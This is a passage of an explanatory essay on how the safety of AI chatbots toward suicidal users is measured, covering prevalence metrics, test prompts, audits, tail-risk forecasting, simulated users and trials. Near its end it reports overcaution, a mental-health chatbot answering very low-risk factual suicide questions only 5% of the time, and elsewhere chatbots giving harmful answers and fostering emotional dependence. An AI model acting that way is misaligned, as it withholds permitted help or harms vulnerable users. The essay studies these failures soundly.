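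Meta's *Q3 2022 Integrity and Safety Reports* (2022) goes further and calls prevalence the best answer to the question "How safe is the platform?" That overstates its value, because prevalence is an average and can't show who is exposed. Meta, then called Facebook, had compared prevalence to the concentration of nitrogen dioxide in the air (Facebook, 2019). But neighbors breathe roughly the same air, while two people in the same house may see completely different posts.

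Suppose a million people each see 100 posts a day, and 0.05% of these 100 million views are of posts that break the rules. Those 50,000 views could be spread among 50,000 people who see one each, or concentrated among 500 people who see nothing else. Prevalence is the same in both cases, but the second is much more worrying, especially if the 500 are teenagers whose feeds are full of posts about self-harm.

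Prevalence also ignores severity within a category. One view of a crude insult counts the same as one view of a call to attack a particular family. If a platform removed many of the insults and left all the calls for violence, its prevalence of hate speech would fall.

The company also writes the rules, so if it permits a kind of post it used to ban, as Meta did in 2025, prevalence can fall without any change in what people see.

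Measuring rare content also requires large samples. At a prevalence of 0.05%, a sample of 10,000 views would contain about five bad ones on average, but could easily contain two or nine by chance. To estimate the prevalence to within a tenth of its value, with 95% confidence, a company would have to label about 770,000 randomly chosen views. For the rarest and worst content, even a sample of that size may contain no examples, in which case the company can only use the rule of three to set an upper bound.

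A chatbot company could use a similar measure, the share of conversations about suicide in which its model gives a harmful answer. OpenAI's 0.15% measures how many users may be in danger, not how often the model's answers fail them. A chatbot's answer usually has only one reader, so the severity of the answer and the vulnerability of that reader would matter much more than the number of views.

### Error rates under European law

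A platform could reduce prevalence to almost nothing by deleting nearly every post, so prevalence needs to be paired with a measure of false alarms. The European Union's Digital Services Act partly provides one by requiring online services that use automated content moderation to publish indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate.

The choice of denominator matters here as much as it did for misses, and a company that wanted to look good would choose the one that gives the lower figure. At the invented safeguard's original threshold, 90% of its flags were false alarms, but false alarms and misses together affected only 0.74% of all users.

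The measured error rate also depends on how the company finds its errors. If it counts a removal as a mistake only when the user appeals and wins, the rate will be low wherever people rarely appeal. It will also leave out all the harmful content that the safeguard missed, because there was no removal to appeal.

The other required numbers in OpenAI's 2025 report, which covers ChatGPT and several other services in the EU, depend heavily on how the company records events. The *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that removing a piece of content and closing the account count as two actions. OpenAI records some warnings to users as suspensions. A user's complaint about content stays in the category the user chose, even if reviewers found a different violation or none.

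The letter doesn't give an error rate and refers readers to separate spreadsheets for the data. It warns that the data may not be comparable between services or between periods. Readers could therefore use the report to learn what kinds of action OpenAI takes, but they would need to be very careful using it to judge whether ChatGPT became safer or is safer than a competitor.

### What robotaxi regulators can measure

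Driverless taxis also fail rarely and in public, but regulators have much better data on them than on AI safeguards. Since 2021 the American road safety agency has required their operators to report certain crashes, including those in which someone is hurt and needs hospital treatment. The industry publishes estimates of how far its cars drive.

Mengesha and colleagues apply their method to these data. Reported crashes involving driverless cars nearly doubled, from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. The cars' mileage more than tripled, from about 57 million miles to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4. Their method gives the "mitigating" classification a weight of 91%, compared with 58.6% for chatbots, mainly because the crash count comes from an official source. The researchers still had to estimate the mileage from industry totals and Waymo's announcements.

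There is no similar duty to report a chatbot's failures to the public. Companies must tell European authorities about serious incidents involving certain AI systems, but the EU's AI Act doesn't require anyone to combine or publish these reports. California's law and a New York law that takes effect in 2027 cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control at a handful of leading developers.

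Robotaxis can also be compared with people driving on the same roads. Americans were dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles when Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation wrote *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used the rule of three to calculate that driverless cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take over 12 years to cover that distance.

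That is the easiest case, because it assumes nobody dies. To estimate the actual death rate to within 20%, the cars would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, about 96 people would die in that distance.

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so researchers can compare them sooner. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues published a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million driverless miles by Waymo's cars. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, the cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The researchers work for Waymo, and human benchmarks require assumptions about minor crashes that people never report, but differences this large are hard to explain by those assumptions alone. The distance was only about a fifth of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, so the study could not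 establish whether the cars also had a lower death rate.

Chatbots have no human baseline like the one drivers provide for self-driving cars. People in crisis also talk to friends, teachers and helpline workers, some of whom respond badly, but nobody records how often. Conversations can last a minute or several months, so they aren't a standard unit like miles.

Even in an industry with good data, one crash can matter more than the crash rate. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

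The crash exposed a specific flaw in Cruise's software, which had not recognized that a person was under the car. Every Cruise vehicle had similar software, and the company recalled 950 of them. There was reason for a strong response to this single failure, even if it may look like the overreaction that the experiments on judgment would predict. An average crash rate would probably not have revealed the problem, because pedestrians so rarely end up under a robotaxi.

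California also accused Cruise of misrepresenting the safety of its cars, and said the company had not at first shown officials video of the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but in 2024 it admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the crash. Regulators who depend on a company for its crash reports and mileage have good reason to act on one concealed failure, because it casts doubt on the numbers they would use to judge how common such failures are.

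## Test prompts and audits of real conversations

Companies and researchers can look for a chatbot's failures without waiting for them to reach the news. They can grade its answers to prepared prompts or simulated conversations (an offline test), or review a sample of real conversations to find what its safeguards missed (an audit).

OpenAI used both methods in its October 2025 report, the source of the 0.15% estimate of users at risk. In an offline test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated grader scored 91% of the new GPT-5 model's answers as compliant with OpenAI's guidelines, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI also estimated that non-compliant answers had become 65% less common in real conversations.

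### Why a test score is not a failure rate

OpenAI deliberately tested ChatGPT on hard cases, so a score of 91% doesn't mean that it failed 9% of suicidal users. The report gives how much the failure rate in real conversations fell, but not the rate itself.

That fall can still be compared with the improvement on the tests, which covered two other topics as well:

| Topic | Test failures, old model | Test failures, new model | Fall in tests | Estimated fall in real use |
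|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Psychosis and mania | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% | 3% | 94% | 80% |

For suicide and self-harm, the two falls are almost equal. For the other topics, the tests alone would have made the remaining problem look about a third of its real size. OpenAI also introduced other safeguards in the same period, so the new model may not account for all of the 65% fall.

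Clinicians also sometimes disagree about what counts as a failure. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to rate more than 1,800 answers, and they judged that the new model gave 52% fewer undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm than GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used. But two clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. Two clinicians who each approved 70% of answers at random would agree 58% of the time.

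This disagreement matters less when comparing two models than when judging one. If the same grader prefers the new model's answers by a wide margin, the answers have probably improved by that grader's standard. But "91% compliant" means compliant with OpenAI's guidelines, and many clinicians would apply a different standard.

### Failure rates in ordinary use

OpenAI's researchers later published the rates that the 2025 report left out. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used an automated grader to look for unsafe help with suicide or self-harm in samples of real ChatGPT conversations. They compared the results with those from OpenAI's tests on hard prompts, which come from conversations where earlier models had failed.

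| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures on hard prompts | 5.1% | 7.2% | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| Failures per 100,000 answers in real use | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

A hard prompt was between 350 and 1,300 times as likely to cause a failure as an ordinary one, depending on the model. If that ratio were constant, developers could divide the test result by it to get the real rate. Because it varied almost fourfold, the tests gave a misleading picture of the trend. GPT-5.1 did 40% worse than GPT-5 on the tests, though the failure rate in real use barely changed. GPT-5.4 had 72% fewer failures than GPT-5.2 on the tests, but the measured fall in real use was 26%.

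Even that 26% could be due to chance. GPT-5.4's rate is based on about 26 failures in roughly 700,000 answers, so the true rate could plausibly be between 2.4 and 5.4 per 100,000.

This series doesn't show the 65% fall that OpenAI announced in October 2025, but the two results are compatible. Williams and colleagues studied only the "Thinking" versions of the models, and their GPT-5 sample includes months before and after the update. They also counted only unsafe assistance, whereas OpenAI's figure covered every answer that fell short of its guidelines.

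The rate of 5 in 100,000 covers all answers, nearly all of which were about something other than suicide. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05% of messages, or 50 in 100,000, contain signs of suicidal thoughts. If every failure came in reply to one of those messages, ChatGPT would be failing on about one in ten of them. This is a rough guess, because the two estimates cover different models and users. The grader's mistakes could also account for the whole rate, since wrongly marking one harmless answer in 20,000 as unsafe would produce 5 apparent failures per 100,000.

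Williams and colleagues used a method that OpenAI calls deployment simulation to try to predict such rates before a model's release. Researchers take recent conversations, delete the old model's last answer from each, have the new model write a replacement, and count the failures. After the release, they count failures in the new model's real conversations to check the forecast.

Among types of failure whose real rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the hard prompts. But across all 20 types tracked for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change.

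The forecasts for self-harm were rather inaccurate. For GPT-5.2, the forecast was 1.3 failures per 100,000 answers, about a quarter of the actual rate. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 5.5 and the actual rate was 3.7, so an estimate from the hard prompts (4.5) was closer.

The most worrying error was in predicting how often answers would encourage unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. The researchers expected the rate to fall slightly with GPT-5.4, from 12.6 to 10.6 per 100,000, but it rose to 32.1. That is about 225 failures in the sample, too many to be due to chance. OpenAI could discover the increase only by looking at real conversations after the release.

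The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to technical differences between the simulation and the live product, some of which they have since fixed. Other limits are harder to remove. The simulation tests one answer at a time, so it can't show how a user would have responded to a better one. The sample also leaves out users who don't let OpenAI train on their data. It excludes ChatGPT's temporary chats too, which someone about to confide suicidal thoughts has an obvious reason to choose.

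Outsiders cannot see OpenAI's logs, but they can run the same simulation on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues' forecasts using WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. That accuracy is enough to distinguish common failures from rare ones, but not to check a claim that a rate fell by 26%.

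### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. For failures this rare, developers can use the near-miss method of Jones and colleagues, which fits a line to the ten riskiest prompts in a small test and extrapolates from it.

A prompt's risk is the probability *p* that the model gives a harmful answer to it. Researchers can estimate *p* by sending the prompt hundreds of times. After testing 1,000 prompts, they can expect roughly one new prompt in 1,000 to be at least as risky as the riskiest one tested, and roughly one in 100 to be at least as risky as the tenth riskiest.

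Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), to get a line they can extend. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that among the riskiest prompts, this score should rise in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so each tenfold increase in prompts divides −ln *p* by about the same number. After extending the line, they convert the result back into a probability.

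Suppose the tenth-riskiest prompt in a test of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of causing a failure, and the riskiest has a 1% chance. Between these two prompts, −ln *p* falls from 6.9 to 4.6, so it is divided by 1.5. If the pattern continues, the forecast is:

| Number of prompts | −ln *p* for the riskiest prompt | Chance that it causes a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% |
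| 10,000 | 3.1 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 13% |

If the developers had sent each of the 1,000 prompts only once, they would very likely have seen no failures. From the forecast, they would learn that a set of 100,000 prompts probably includes one that fails about an eighth of the time.

The same line helps estimate how many prompts exceed a given level of risk and the probability of at least one failure. That probability can be high even when no single prompt looks dangerous. If each of 100,000 prompts had a one in 50,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 86%.

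A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts, underestimated the worst risk 72% of the time, about twice as often as the straight line did. The curve's fit depends mostly on typical prompts, which provide little information about the extremes.

The forecasts depend on the test prompts coming from the same population as the real ones. Jones and colleagues guaranteed this by generating all the prompts the same way and splitting them into a small test set and a large "deployment" set. Their main experiments involved requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, and the deployment set was at most 1,000 times as large as the test set. A company forecasting failures with suicidal users would have to extrapolate much further, and its users might behave differently when the product changed.

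*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* later refined the approach. It reworded 309 requests 25 ways each, then used 30% of the resulting 7,725 prompts to predict the worst case among the other 70%. The predictions were reliable, although predicting risk among rewordings of 309 requests is easier than predicting what millions of strangers will write.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains AI agents so that a small set of tasks gives a good prediction of their worst failures. Such an agent isn't necessarily safer, but its developers would have a better idea of the risk before release. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses the loss of precision that makes deployment simulation unsuitable for very rare events. It also examines how prompts and answers change as failures become more severe.

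### Simulated people in crisis

All these forecasts need realistic test prompts, and public tests contain very few from people in crisis. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) classified 18,707 questions from six well-known tests of health advice. Only 73 involved suicidal thoughts and 36 involved self-harm, and most of these came from posts on a medical forum. The newer tests, which include conversations with a chatbot, contributed only nine of the questions about suicidal thoughts and five of those about self-harm. A model could handle all of these questions badly and lose less than one percentage point of its overall score.

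Researchers have therefore built tests with simulated users. One of the most detailed, *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), simulates teenagers. Twelve clinicians wrote 106 scenarios based on their experience, and a language model played the teenager in conversations of up to 20 exchanges with 18 chatbots. At key moments, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy differently, for example by having the teenager accept an offer of help in one and refuse it in another. This produced 983 versions of the scenarios and 32,555 conversations, which a second language model graded on 22 safety criteria.

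The researchers ran the scenarios with and without a prompt that told the chatbot the user was 13 to 17 years old and that safety came first. The prompt reduced the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, and every chatbot improved. Failures involving emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%. But when a teenager only hinted at suicidal thoughts, chatbots failed to respond properly in 52% of cases with or without the prompt. Where self-harm came up, the failure rate stayed close to 75%.

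Many chatbots write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning offers some explanation of their failures. In the opening exchange, 30% of the warning signs that clinicians had marked appeared in the reasoning but were not treated as dangers. Telling a chatbot to put safety first doesn't help much if it mistakes a warning sign for an ordinary detail. Even when the reasoning did identify the danger, the answer failed 58% of the time if the chatbot had not planned everything the situation called for, and 14% of the time if it had.

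Mock and colleagues calculated the 43.3% by scenario, not by conversation. They counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any of the scenario's roughly nine versions. If each of nine versions independently had a 6% chance of failure, about 43% of scenarios would contain at least one failure. The real versions aren't independent, but when the researchers compared individual conversations in which the teenager accepted or refused help, the failure rates without the prompt were only 20% and 24%. Counting by scenario is a sensible way to find weaknesses, since a real teenager might behave in any of the nine ways, but it's a poor way to estimate how many teenagers a chatbot fails.

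The grading is also less certain than it first appears. The automated grader matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of 612 judgments, but most of these were about whether a criterion applied at all. Only 58 were about the quality of an answer when one did, and agreement on those was 0.66, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Clinicians thought the simulated teenagers were realistic, but the researchers didn't ask any teenagers.

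*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) starts from 18 publicly reported cases in which a chatbot had allegedly contributed to suicide, psychosis, violence or other serious harm. GPT-5 turned these into 2,160 scenarios by varying the user's age, sex, income and circumstances, and wrote messages in which the user gradually got worse. Four models answered them, producing 157,054 exchanges in total. This is a good use of single cases because each one becomes a set of tests for other chatbots.

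A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, then judged whether each answer would improve or worsen the situation. On average, GPT-5 improved it 87% of the time, and a model popular for role-playing only 26%. All four models are now old, but one pattern matches the newer results on teenagers. GPT-5's answers were helpful less often at the first signs of trouble (76% of the time) than by the fourth stage, when the crisis was obvious (93%).

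These percentages are weaker evidence than they might seem from the number of exchanges. The researchers wrote the user's messages in advance, so the user got worse no matter how good the answers were. GPT-5-mini, which graded the answers, didn't see the earlier conversation but saw a description of the scenario that included the expected outcome. A person grading with that information would be prone to hindsight bias. It's also awkward that GPT-5 came first on scenarios it wrote, with a smaller version of it as the grader.

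Another problem is that researchers often test a model without the instructions and other safeguards that surround it in a product. Anthropic runs its suicide and self-harm tests without Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that the company gives Claude on its website, to see the model's own tendencies more clearly. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had become worse in some ways at discussing suicide and self-harm, and that changing the system prompt had largely fixed this. It found that the next version, Mythos 5.1, gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and that the system prompt again improved the model's handling of harm.

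Tests of the model alone may therefore exaggerate the danger to people who use Claude's website. They are more relevant to people who use other companies' apps built on the same model, since those apps may give it weaker instructions or none.

A model can also fail by giving no answer. In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models support people in distress, Claude Fable 5 returned a blank reply in up to 7.5% of attempts. Most of these blanks began with the first reply. A test that checked only for harmful text would count a blank as safe, but someone who has just asked for help might take it as a refusal to listen.

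### An audit of 20,000 sessions

Audits examine conversations with real users, so they avoid the problem of realism. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. But the paper includes enough detail for readers to recalculate its results, and few companies publish that much.

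Ash has two safeguards. The chatbot should offer crisis resources, such as the 988 line, when a user seems to be at risk. A separate classifier scans what the user writes and shows a banner with crisis resources if it detects danger. The researchers wanted to know how often both failed.

They drew 10,000 random sessions from September 2025 and 10,000 from December. Clinicians would have taken too long to read them all, so a language model screened each session four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and flagged 800. The safeguard classifier had already caught 456 of these, and psychologists read the other 344. They confirmed risk in 80 and found no sign of it in 264. The chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80. In the other three, which all involved self-harm rather than suicide, neither safeguard had offered any.

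Whether three failures is a good result depends on the denominator:

| Denominator | Sessions | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions in the sample | 20,000 | 0.015% |
| Sessions the screening model flagged | 800 | 0.38% |
| Flagged sessions, without those the psychologists cleared | 536 | 0.56% |
| Confirmed cases that the classifier missed | 80 | 3.75% |

All four percentages are correct, but the largest is 250 times the smallest. The first is low mainly because most sessions had nothing to do with self-harm. The second, which the researchers emphasize in their summary, includes 264 sessions in which the psychologists found no risk. The last measures how well the chatbot works as a backup when the classifier fails. It is based on only 80 cases, so the true value could plausibly be from about 1% to 11%.

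The researchers say their primary measure is the share of clinician-confirmed cases in which neither safeguard offered help. By that definition, the rate is 3 in 80, because the psychologists confirmed only 80 cases. But the psychologists never reviewed the 456 sessions that the classifier caught. If all 456 were real cases, the rate would be 0.56%, and if none were, it would be 3.75%. The headline figure of 0.38% is below that range.

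The audit could also have missed failures in the 19,200 sessions that the screening model didn't flag. To check, the researchers drew 600 random sessions from the whole sample and gave them to clinicians who didn't know how the screening model or the classifier had labeled them. The clinicians found six users at risk, and Ash had offered crisis resources to all six. By the rule of three, zero failures in 600 sessions gives an upper bound of 0.5% on the share of sessions with a failure.

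That bound, too, is a share of all sessions. If 1% of users are at risk, as in this sample, a failure rate of 0.5% of all sessions would mean that Ash failed half of the people who needed help. The sample included six at-risk sessions and no failures among them, so the exact version of the rule, (1 − *p*)⁶ = 0.05, gives an upper bound of 39% on the failure rate for at-risk users. The random sample therefore can't rule out that Ash fails more than a third of them. It probably does much better, given the 77 successes out of 80, but those came from sessions that the screening model had flagged. To bring the bound down to 1%, clinicians would need to review about 300 at-risk sessions and find no failures, which at this prevalence would mean reading about 30,000 random sessions.

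Stamatis and colleagues found three failures and estimate that the whole sample contained between 3 and 5.5. The upper figure assumes that the screening model detects only 54% of at-risk sessions, the lowest rate compatible with its success on all six. The estimate also assumes that the screening model is as likely to flag Ash's failures as Ash's successes. But Ash and the screening model are both language models, and they may miss the same subtle hints. The user would then get no help, and no psychologist would see the session.

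The sample also included only people who had agreed to share their data for research. They may trust Ash more than other users do, or be in less distress.

### Where tests and audits disagree

Stamatis and colleagues also ran Ash and several general-purpose models through four published tests. Two of the tests were of little use for comparing the models, because Ash and the others all scored close to 100%. In one of those two, the models faced persistent attempts to get information about suicide or self-harm methods. The audit's three failures were of a different kind. In one, the user mentioned self-harm with an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of a session.

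The audit also found that the chatbot succeeded in a case a test writer would have been unlikely to think of. One user had invented a private code of shapes and colors to refer to self-harm and the strength of the urge. When the user wrote only in the code, the classifier missed it, but the chatbot understood and offered crisis resources.

On a third test, Ash gave potentially harmful answers 6.2% of the time, compared with 18% to 52% for the other models. The fourth test suggests that this safety may make Ash less helpful. It included factual questions that clinicians rated as very low risk, such as how many Americans die by suicide each year. GPT-5 answered these directly every time, and Ash only 5% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that this could be excessive avoidance, but their audit couldn't settle the matter because it looked only for misses, not for users with harmless questions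 whom Ash had put off.

Failure rates are generally far higher in tests than in audits, as we should expect when testers pick difficult cases. So we can't conclude from the 52% in the teenage simulations that chatbots fail half of all suicidal teenagers, or from Ash's 0.015% that simulated tests exaggerate the danger. The disagreement is more serious when a test and an audit move in opposite directions, as when OpenAI's forecast of emotional dependence fell and the real rate more than doubled. A large audit with an unchanged grader is better evidence of whether things got better or worse in use. Tests are better for finding a weakness before anyone gets hurt, and for comparing chatbots whose makers don't share their logs.

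Audits are also hard to compare with one another. Ash's three failures amount to 15 per 100,000 sessions, and GPT-5.4's rate was 3.7 per 100,000 answers, but a session contains many answers. The kinds of failure also differed, since Ash's were missing helpline numbers and GPT-5.4's were answers that gave unsafe help.

### Why offering a helpline is only a proxy

The psychologists who reviewed Ash's sessions agreed with each other 97% of the time, far more often than the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers. The psychologists had an easier question, because whether a session contains a crisis resource is mostly a matter of fact, while deciding whether an answer is desirable takes judgment. Their measurements were more reliable as a result, but they were measuring something less important.

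In one of the three conversations that the audit counted as failures, Ash calmed a user who wanted to self-harm but didn't mention a helpline. The user left feedback afterwards saying that they felt much better and that the urge had gone away. They had received crisis resources a week before the conversation and received them again three days after it. The audit would have counted the conversation as a success if Ash had given the number, even if the user had then closed the app in despair.

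Whether a chatbot offers a helpline has also become too easy a test. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations, run with 17 chatbots in September 2026, in which a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts. The chatbot's first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of them, so all the chatbots scored nearly perfectly and the test barely distinguished between them.

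The script then had the user refuse the help up to ten times. People often refuse help in real life. Research cited by Nepal and colleagues found that only a minority of people who see a crisis line's number while searching online about suicide call it. In the test, Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals.

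Ranking the chatbots by persistence would be using another proxy. The four Claude models rarely repeated the recommendation, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. After the user changed the subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies. Chatbots urged the user to get help in 8,818 replies, but in only 2% of those did they ask what was stopping the user, although suicide prevention trainers teach the public to find that out.

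The newer version gave up sooner in all five pairs of versions the researchers compared. This may be a decline in safety, or the newer versions may be better at keeping a reluctant person talking. Nepal and colleagues say nobody has established how persistent a chatbot should be, and a scripted user can't go on to call a helpline or recover.

For a helpline number to prevent harm, the user has to read it, call, get through and be helped by the conversation. Tests and audits usually cover only what the chatbot does, so trials and natural experiments are needed to find out whether the other steps follow. A company that treats offering the number as the goal could get a perfect score by adding it to every answer ChatGPT or Ash gives, including answers to unrelated questions.

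## Trials and natural experiments on prevented harm

Researchers estimate prevented harm by comparing people who had a safeguard with similar people who did not. In a trial, they assign people to the two groups at random. In a natural experiment, a rule or a sudden change has already divided similar people into those with the safeguard and those without it.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new safeguard reduces suicides by a quarter. It gives the safeguard to half the participants, chosen at random, and follows everyone for a year. If a share *p*₁ of people die without the safeguard and a share *p*₂ die with it, the number of people needed in each group is about

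*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 gives the trial at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives it an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size (80% power). The part in square brackets reflects how much the two death counts vary by chance.

In a high-risk group with 100 suicides per 100,000 people a year, *p*₁ is 0.001 and *p*₂ is 0.00075, so the company needs about 220,000 people in each group. At the worldwide rate of about 9 per 100,000, it needs 2.4 million in each. In either trial, about 220 people would die in the group without the safeguard and 165 in the group with it. The number of deaths determines what a trial can detect, so a trial in a low-risk population needs many more people.

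Smaller effects need far more people:

| Fall in suicides | Deaths needed without the safeguard | People per group, at 100 per 100,000 | People per group, at 9 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 220 | 220,000 | 2.4 million |
| 10% | 1,500 | 1.5 million | 17 million |
| 5% | 6,100 | 6.1 million | 68 million |
| 1% | 156,000 | 156 million | 1.7 billion |

A safeguard that reduced suicides among ChatGPT's users by 1% would save about 720 people a year, by the earlier estimate. OpenAI would need more than four times the 800 million users it had in October 2025 to detect that reduction within a year. If it divided those 800 million into two equal groups, the smallest reduction it could reliably detect in that time would be about 2%.

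The company can run a much smaller trial by randomizing only the users its classifier flags. Suppose those users account for a fifth of all suicides among its users, and the safeguard prevents a quarter of those. Suicides among all users would then fall by only 5%, and a trial would need 68 million people per group to detect that. If the company instead runs the classifier on everyone and randomizes only the response that flagged users get, it needs 220,000 flagged users per group, assuming their suicide risk is 100 per 100,000. ChatGPT probably has that many, given OpenAI's estimate of 1.2 million at-risk users a week.

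### Missing outcomes and withheld help

OpenAI has enough users for a trial, but it usually doesn't learn which of them die. To find out, it would have to match accounts to death records, and many people would object to a company linking their most private conversations to a government register.

It would also be hard to justify withholding help from half of the people who seem to be in danger. Medical researchers face the same difficulty. In *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, a commentary with George Dawson, Pies (2026) writes that drug companies exclude actively suicidal patients from most of their large trials to limit their liability. The participants are therefore at lower risk than the patients doctors usually treat.

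When researchers do include suicidal patients, they protect them with hospital care, monitoring and emergency treatment. As Wilkinson (2026) explains in *Rapid Antidepressants and Suicide Risk*, these protections make it harder to detect any additional benefit of the treatment being tested. If the protections halved deaths in both groups, for example, the trial would need twice as many people.

One solution is to compare two responses that both seem reasonable, such as a banner with a helpline number and a message that also asks what might stop the user from calling. Nobody goes without help, but the trial measures only the difference between the two effects, which is probably smaller than either effect alone.

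Researchers can also choose an outcome more common than death. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, a plan for a trial in American health systems, used suicide attempts. About 3.8% of eligible patients were likely to make an attempt within 18 months. To have a 90% chance of detecting a 25% fall, the researchers planned to enroll 6,500 patients in each of three groups. They chose 25% because health system managers told them a smaller benefit would probably not persuade anyone to adopt the program.

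In results published in 2022, Gregory Simon and colleagues found that neither of the two programs they tested reduced self-harm. Patients offered an online course in coping skills harmed themselves at a rate 29% higher than patients who received only usual care. The course taught techniques from an established therapy, and few people would have predicted that offering it could make things worse. Without the comparison group, the researchers would have seen thousands of patients who were offered help and did not harm themselves, and might well have concluded that the help worked.

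An even nearer outcome for a chatbot is whether the user contacts a helpline. If 5% of flagged users call after seeing the current banner and 6% call after seeing a new one, a trial needs only about 8,200 people per group to detect the difference. But the extra calls may not prevent many deaths. Suppose, generously, that calling halves a person's risk of suicide over the next year, and that callers are otherwise at the same risk as other flagged users. The new banner would then reduce suicides among flagged users by about 0.5%, and a trial would need over 600 million flagged users per group to detect that. A company can test which banner leads to more calls, but it has to rely on other research to learn how much a call helps.

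### Staggered rollouts

Even if everyone should eventually get a safeguard, researchers can randomize the order in which people get it. In a stepped-wedge trial, regions start a program at different times, and researchers compare those that have started with those still waiting. This helps separate the program's effect from that of the season, the economy or a celebrity's death, which would affect both groups at once.

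*Protocol for a stepped-wedge, cluster randomized controlled trial* describes a trial of LifeSpan, a suicide prevention program in four Australian communities. The researchers planned to count suicide attempts by linking ambulance, emergency department and hospital records, and to compare the results with those in the rest of New South Wales. A similar trial in the Dutch province of Noord-Brabant used suicides as its main outcome. According to *A regional systems intervention for suicide prevention in the Netherlands (SUPREMOCOL)*, detecting a 20% fall required at least 184 suicides a year, and the province had 365 in 2017.

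An AI company could introduce a safeguard in the same way, and many companies already release features gradually. It could compare regional death statistics without tracing individual users, but the effect would be too small to detect. If a tenth of a region's people use the chatbot, and the safeguard reduces suicides among them by 5%, the region's total falls by 0.5%. Calls to the 988 crisis line are a more promising measure. The line's records show how many calls it answers from each American state, so a company that introduced a new prompt in randomly chosen states could check whether calls rose there first. The prompt would have to generate enough extra calls to be detectable against the usual volume.

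### What helplines and prompts achieve

Most evidence on crisis lines comes from measuring how callers feel before and after a call. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review published in September 2026, found nine studies of telephone lines in countries including the United States, Britain, Taiwan and Lebanon. Suicidal distress fell after the call in all nine.

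Callers' improvement is encouraging, but people tend to call crisis lines at their worst moments, and intense distress often eases within hours anyway. Without a similar group that did not call, researchers can't tell how much of the improvement was due to the call. *Intervention among Suicidal Men* describes an earlier review of 18 studies that reached a similarly hopeful conclusion about callers' immediate risk but warned of "sub-optimal designs and outcome measures". Most lines let callers remain anonymous, which encourages people to call but makes it hard to find out how they are a month later.

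A study published in April 2026 measured deaths instead. In July 2022 the United States replaced the ten-digit number of its national crisis line with 988. Vishal Patel of Harvard Medical School and colleagues used death records going back to 1999 to predict how many people aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide without the change (HealthDay, 2026). They predicted 39,901 deaths by the end of 2024. There were 35,529, which is 4,372 fewer, or 11%, according to AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026). *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* (Shastri, 2026) described the result as a sign that the program is working.

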